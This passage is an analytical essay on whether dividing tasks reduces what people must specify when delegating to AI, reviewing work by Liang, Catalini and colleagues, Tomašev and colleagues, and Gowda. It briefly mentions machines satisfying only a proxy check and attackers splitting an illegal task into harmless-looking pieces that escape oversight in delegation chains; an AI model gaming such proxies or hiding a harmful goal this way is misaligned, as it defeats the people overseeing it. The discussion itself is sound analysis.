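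Suppose a town council wants a website for booking its sports halls, but has not decided whether clubs may cancel on the day of a booking. A language that can express the cancellation rule in one line is little help. Brooks applied the same argument to the AI of the 1980s, and expected only marginal gains from making it easier to say what one wants. The sceptic extends this to decomposition, because the council still has to decide the cancellation rule even if it gets its own subtask.

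Two things weaken this premise. Brooks himself recommended rapid prototyping, in which developers build a rough version early so that clients can react to it. If that works, the way people organise a project can help them decide what they want. Language models can also now infer many decisions that a client would once have had to make explicitly, so the council has to settle only those that the model would get wrong.

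### A task with 1,000 decisions

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this into a simple model. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the machine cannot reliably predict what the person wants. If I is the total information in the person's intent and M is the amount the machine can already infer, the person has to specify

I − M ≈ νE

Suppose the council's website involves 1,000 decisions, of which 10 per cent are novel. The model can infer that a booking form needs a date, but not whether youth clubs get priority on Saturdays. The council has to specify the 100 novel decisions.

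If the website is divided into ten parts with 100 decisions each, and the novel decisions are evenly spread, each part has ten novel decisions and the total is still 100. Other divisions change the total. In the table, each interface is assumed to raise two new questions that the model cannot answer.

| Division | Decisions the council must specify |
|---|---|
| Undivided | 100 |
| Ten parts, no new questions at the interfaces | 100 |
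| Ten parts in a chain (9 interfaces) | 100 + 18 = 118 |
| Ten parts, every pair connected (45 interfaces) | 100 + 90 = 190 |
| A chain in which two parts are standard products | 80 + 18 = 98 |
| A chain in which five parts follow the same rules | 60 + 18 = 78 |

Standard parts reduce how much has to be specified because the council accepts whatever a ready-made login system and payment service do. This can mean giving up a preference instead of communicating it. For example, the council might want clubs to pay by monthly invoice but settle for card payments.

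Repeated parts reduce the total number of decisions because the council has to specify them only once. If five of the parts each handle bookings for one hall, ten decisions can cover all five, which saves 40. The council could have saved the same 40 without dividing the website by saying "treat all five halls alike". Dividing the task helps if it makes people notice the repetition.

The inferred part of the intent, M, can matter more than dividing the task. If a better model reduced the novel decisions from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the council would have to specify ten decisions instead of 100. But a website twice as large would still need twice as many. Liang concludes that better AI reduces human effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task unless the machine can handle everything.

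That conclusion depends on assumptions that Liang states openly. The decisions are roughly independent, so settling one does not settle others. "Treat all five halls alike" breaks this assumption. The machine also does not learn during the task. If it did, and the chance that a decision was novel fell to 1/t by the t-th decision, the expected number of novel decisions among 1,000 would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

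Liang says that no current system learns like this, and considers it the likeliest way for the model to fail.

Liang counts the effort of dividing a task separately from the effort of specifying, checking and correcting. In one simulation, the machine infers 99 per cent of the intent and the person's effort falls to 6 per cent of the task's size. Checking makes up five-sixths of that effort, but only because Liang set it in advance at 5 per cent of the task's size. The simulations illustrate the model but do not test it.

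The evidence from practice is also weak. Liang cites a 2025 trial in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19 per cent slower on their own projects, and attributes the slowdown to the tasks being highly novel. But Liang has no separate measure of novelty, and could have used the same model to explain a speed-up by calling the tasks routine.

Dividing work among more people also adds work, because they must keep a consistent understanding of the goal. Liang counts n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people in a team of n. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the fastest team for a task of 5,000 decisions shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with very capable AI. The team shrinks because AI leaves each person less work to do, and because each person's faster output gives the others more to fit together.

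### Finding misunderstandings early

The total number of decisions doesn't show when people discover their mistakes. Suppose the council wants a discount for "residents", including people who only work in the town, but the model gives the discount only to people who live there, which affects all ten parts of the website. The developers may have to revisit 1,000 decisions if the council first sees the website when it is finished, but only 100 if it sees a working page for one hall after the first part.

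Dividing a task also makes small mistakes easier to contain. Liang calculates that if each decision has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, 100 decisions have only a 37 per cent chance of all being correct. To keep an 80 per cent chance that each stretch of work is free of mistakes, someone has to check it every 22 decisions, which means 46 checks for the website. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, five checks would be enough.

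Early checks also change what people want, as the participants who graded tweets found. This is evidence against the premise that dividing a task doesn't help people decide what it should achieve. The council, for example, may not have thought about commuters until it saw a price written down.

Early results often make the specification longer. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal sounds complete until the agent proposes an app that is barely legal, or one that would collapse after six months. Each time the person objects, they add a condition that they wanted all along or would have wanted on seeing the result. The longer specification is therefore closer to what the person intended, and they find the gap before spending the money.

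The benefit depends on choosing parts that the client can judge. The council could learn about its prices from a working page for one hall, but not from a finished database. Nobody can see a clash between two parts until both exist, so the premises about interfaces and the original requirement still hold.

### Rejecting what one could not have described

People can often reject a bad result even if they could not have described a good one. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that safe use of AI therefore depends on affordable checking, not on a full specification. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the machine found it. In their economic model, a task is safe to hand over if the machine is cheaper than a person and checking the result costs less than someone is willing to pay for the check.

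Dividing a task can make this kind of checking far more efficient. Suppose the council wants ten pages of text in a friendly tone that none of its members can define, and the model gets the tone of each page right half the time. If the council can only accept or reject all ten pages together, a set has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance of being acceptable, so the model would have to write 1,024 sets on average, or 10,240 pages. If the council judges each page separately, the model needs two attempts per page on average, or 20 pages in total, and the council still doesn't have to write down what the tone should be.

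This is a strong reply to the premise that someone must specify every part, because the council has replaced ten written specifications with about 20 quick judgements. But it still assumes that ten acceptable pages make an acceptable set. Each page might be friendly, yet all ten might open with the same joke. The council would have to read the pages together to notice, and it would then be applying its original requirement, even if it had never written that requirement down.

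The saving also has limits. Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge a hundred agents'. It may also be impossible to turn their judgement into a rule that a machine could apply. If the council wanted 10,000 pages a week, it would need either many more readers or a written standard.

Some bad results look good at first. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects, and software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. Dividing a task into small parts doesn't help if the harm takes years to appear or if nobody looking at a part could recognise it. Both examples illustrate an economic model, so they don't show how often results are easy enough to check.

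Liang is more doubtful about checking, because knowing whether an output is correct does not reveal the correct one. That is true of a single verdict, but the council reached its ten pages through repeated verdicts. Liang's own formula for tasks with automatic checks allows for this. If the checks were perfect and the machine corrected 80 per cent of its failures, the council's 100 novel decisions would fall to 20. But the 80 per cent is an assumption, and someone would have to write the checks, which are themselves a specification.

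### Requirements that no part can check

If checking matters most, an obvious rule is to keep dividing a task until every part can be checked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls this *contract-first decomposition*. Under this rule, an agent may delegate a subtask only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps dividing the subtask until the pieces can be verified with available methods, such as automated tests or formal proofs.

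The rule works well if a check exists but takes too much effort or is hard to see. Nobody can quickly check "a good lunch for 60", but someone can count the meals, measure their temperature and note when they arrive. Negotiating and verifying each piece also takes effort, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping the procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake.

But the rule cannot create a check for a requirement that has none. If someone divided such a requirement into checkable parts and proved the composition claim, running all the checks would be a way of checking the whole. The checks might be too strict, as the fixed shares of the workshop budget were, but they would still be a check. So if nobody knows how to check a requirement, nobody can divide it into checkable parts that are known to guarantee it.

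Tomašev and colleagues use a request for a compelling logo as an example of a subjective task. An agent could divide the task until a program could check every part, such as the colour contrast and whether the name is readable at a small size. A dull logo could still pass every check. Whoever ordered the logo must therefore judge the finished design or accept the checks as a proxy, with the usual risk that a machine will satisfy only the proxy.

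Tomašev and colleagues recognise much of this. They expect subjective tasks to need a person who gives repeated feedback, and they accept that people may disagree even with a precise marking scheme. To settle disputes, they propose holding a deposit from whoever does the work and letting a panel of experts or AI agents decide who gets it. The panel would still have to decide what counts as compelling.

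Tomašev and colleagues also note that an attacker can split an illegal task into pieces that each look harmless, so some harmful goals become visible only when someone combines the results. Long chains of delegation make these goals harder to notice, since the person at the start cannot inspect every agent further down. They propose points in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Stopping gives that person another chance to apply the original requirement, which perhaps no agent further down has seen in full.

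The proposal includes no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how often dividing a task would produce good checks and how often it would produce proxies. Nothing in the proposal contradicts the premise about the original requirement.

### Leaving the model only what is uncertain

Another approach is to relieve the model of every step that has a definite answer. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tried this on software for editing three-dimensional scenes. To handle a request such as "make the chair legs 10 per cent longer", the system has to find the right objects, choose an operation and extract the amount. At first a language model did all of this. Gowda then had an ordinary program find the objects, choose the operation and split up requests that contained several operations, unless the wording was ambiguous. The model still extracted amounts and named unlabelled objects.

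Gowda tested nine models on 88 examples. The table shows the percentage of correct results for the smallest model, which has about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest overall score.

| Subtask | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Claude Fable 5.1, before | Claude Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
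| Finding the objects | 5 | 91 | 68 | 91 |
| Choosing the operation | 9 | 86 | 100 | 86 |
| Extracting amounts | 68 | 86 | 95 | 91 |
| Handling several operations | 0 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Naming unlabelled objects | 67 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Overall | 27 | 85 | 89 | 90 |

Dividing the task made a tiny model almost as good as a very capable one, and cut the time for its full set of tests from 92 seconds to 11. The strongest model's overall score rose by only one point. The six strongest models became less accurate at choosing the operation, falling from between 95 and 100 per cent to 86. All nine models scored 86 per cent because a fixed rule, written for a weak model, almost always chose the operation before the model could, so the strong models repeated the rule's mistakes.

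These results come from one piece of software and a small set of examples, and most of the figures for the larger models come from a single run. Gowda describes similar designs for other tasks but did not measure them.

The program can find "the chair legs" and choose an operation only because someone has already labelled the legs and written a fixed list of operations. Gowda acknowledges that this work is "moved, not removed". But the same labels and rules serve every later request. If preparing a scene took 500 decisions and saved five on each request, the savings would equal the preparation after 100 requests. Beyond that point the total is lower than it would have been without the preparation, so the sceptic's "never" is too strong, although someone still had to specify every part once.

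The one subtask Gowda could not take away from the model is naming unlabelled objects, and everything else depends on the labels this would produce. The method therefore suits files, databases and labelled scenes. Gowda does not claim that it extends to unlabelled material or to qualities such as the voice of prose.

The tests also supplied the correct edit for each request, so they could not show whether a request expressed what a user wanted. Someone might ask for a bigger chair when the problem is that the table beside it is too large. The program would find the chair and the model would extract the amount, but the room would still look wrong.
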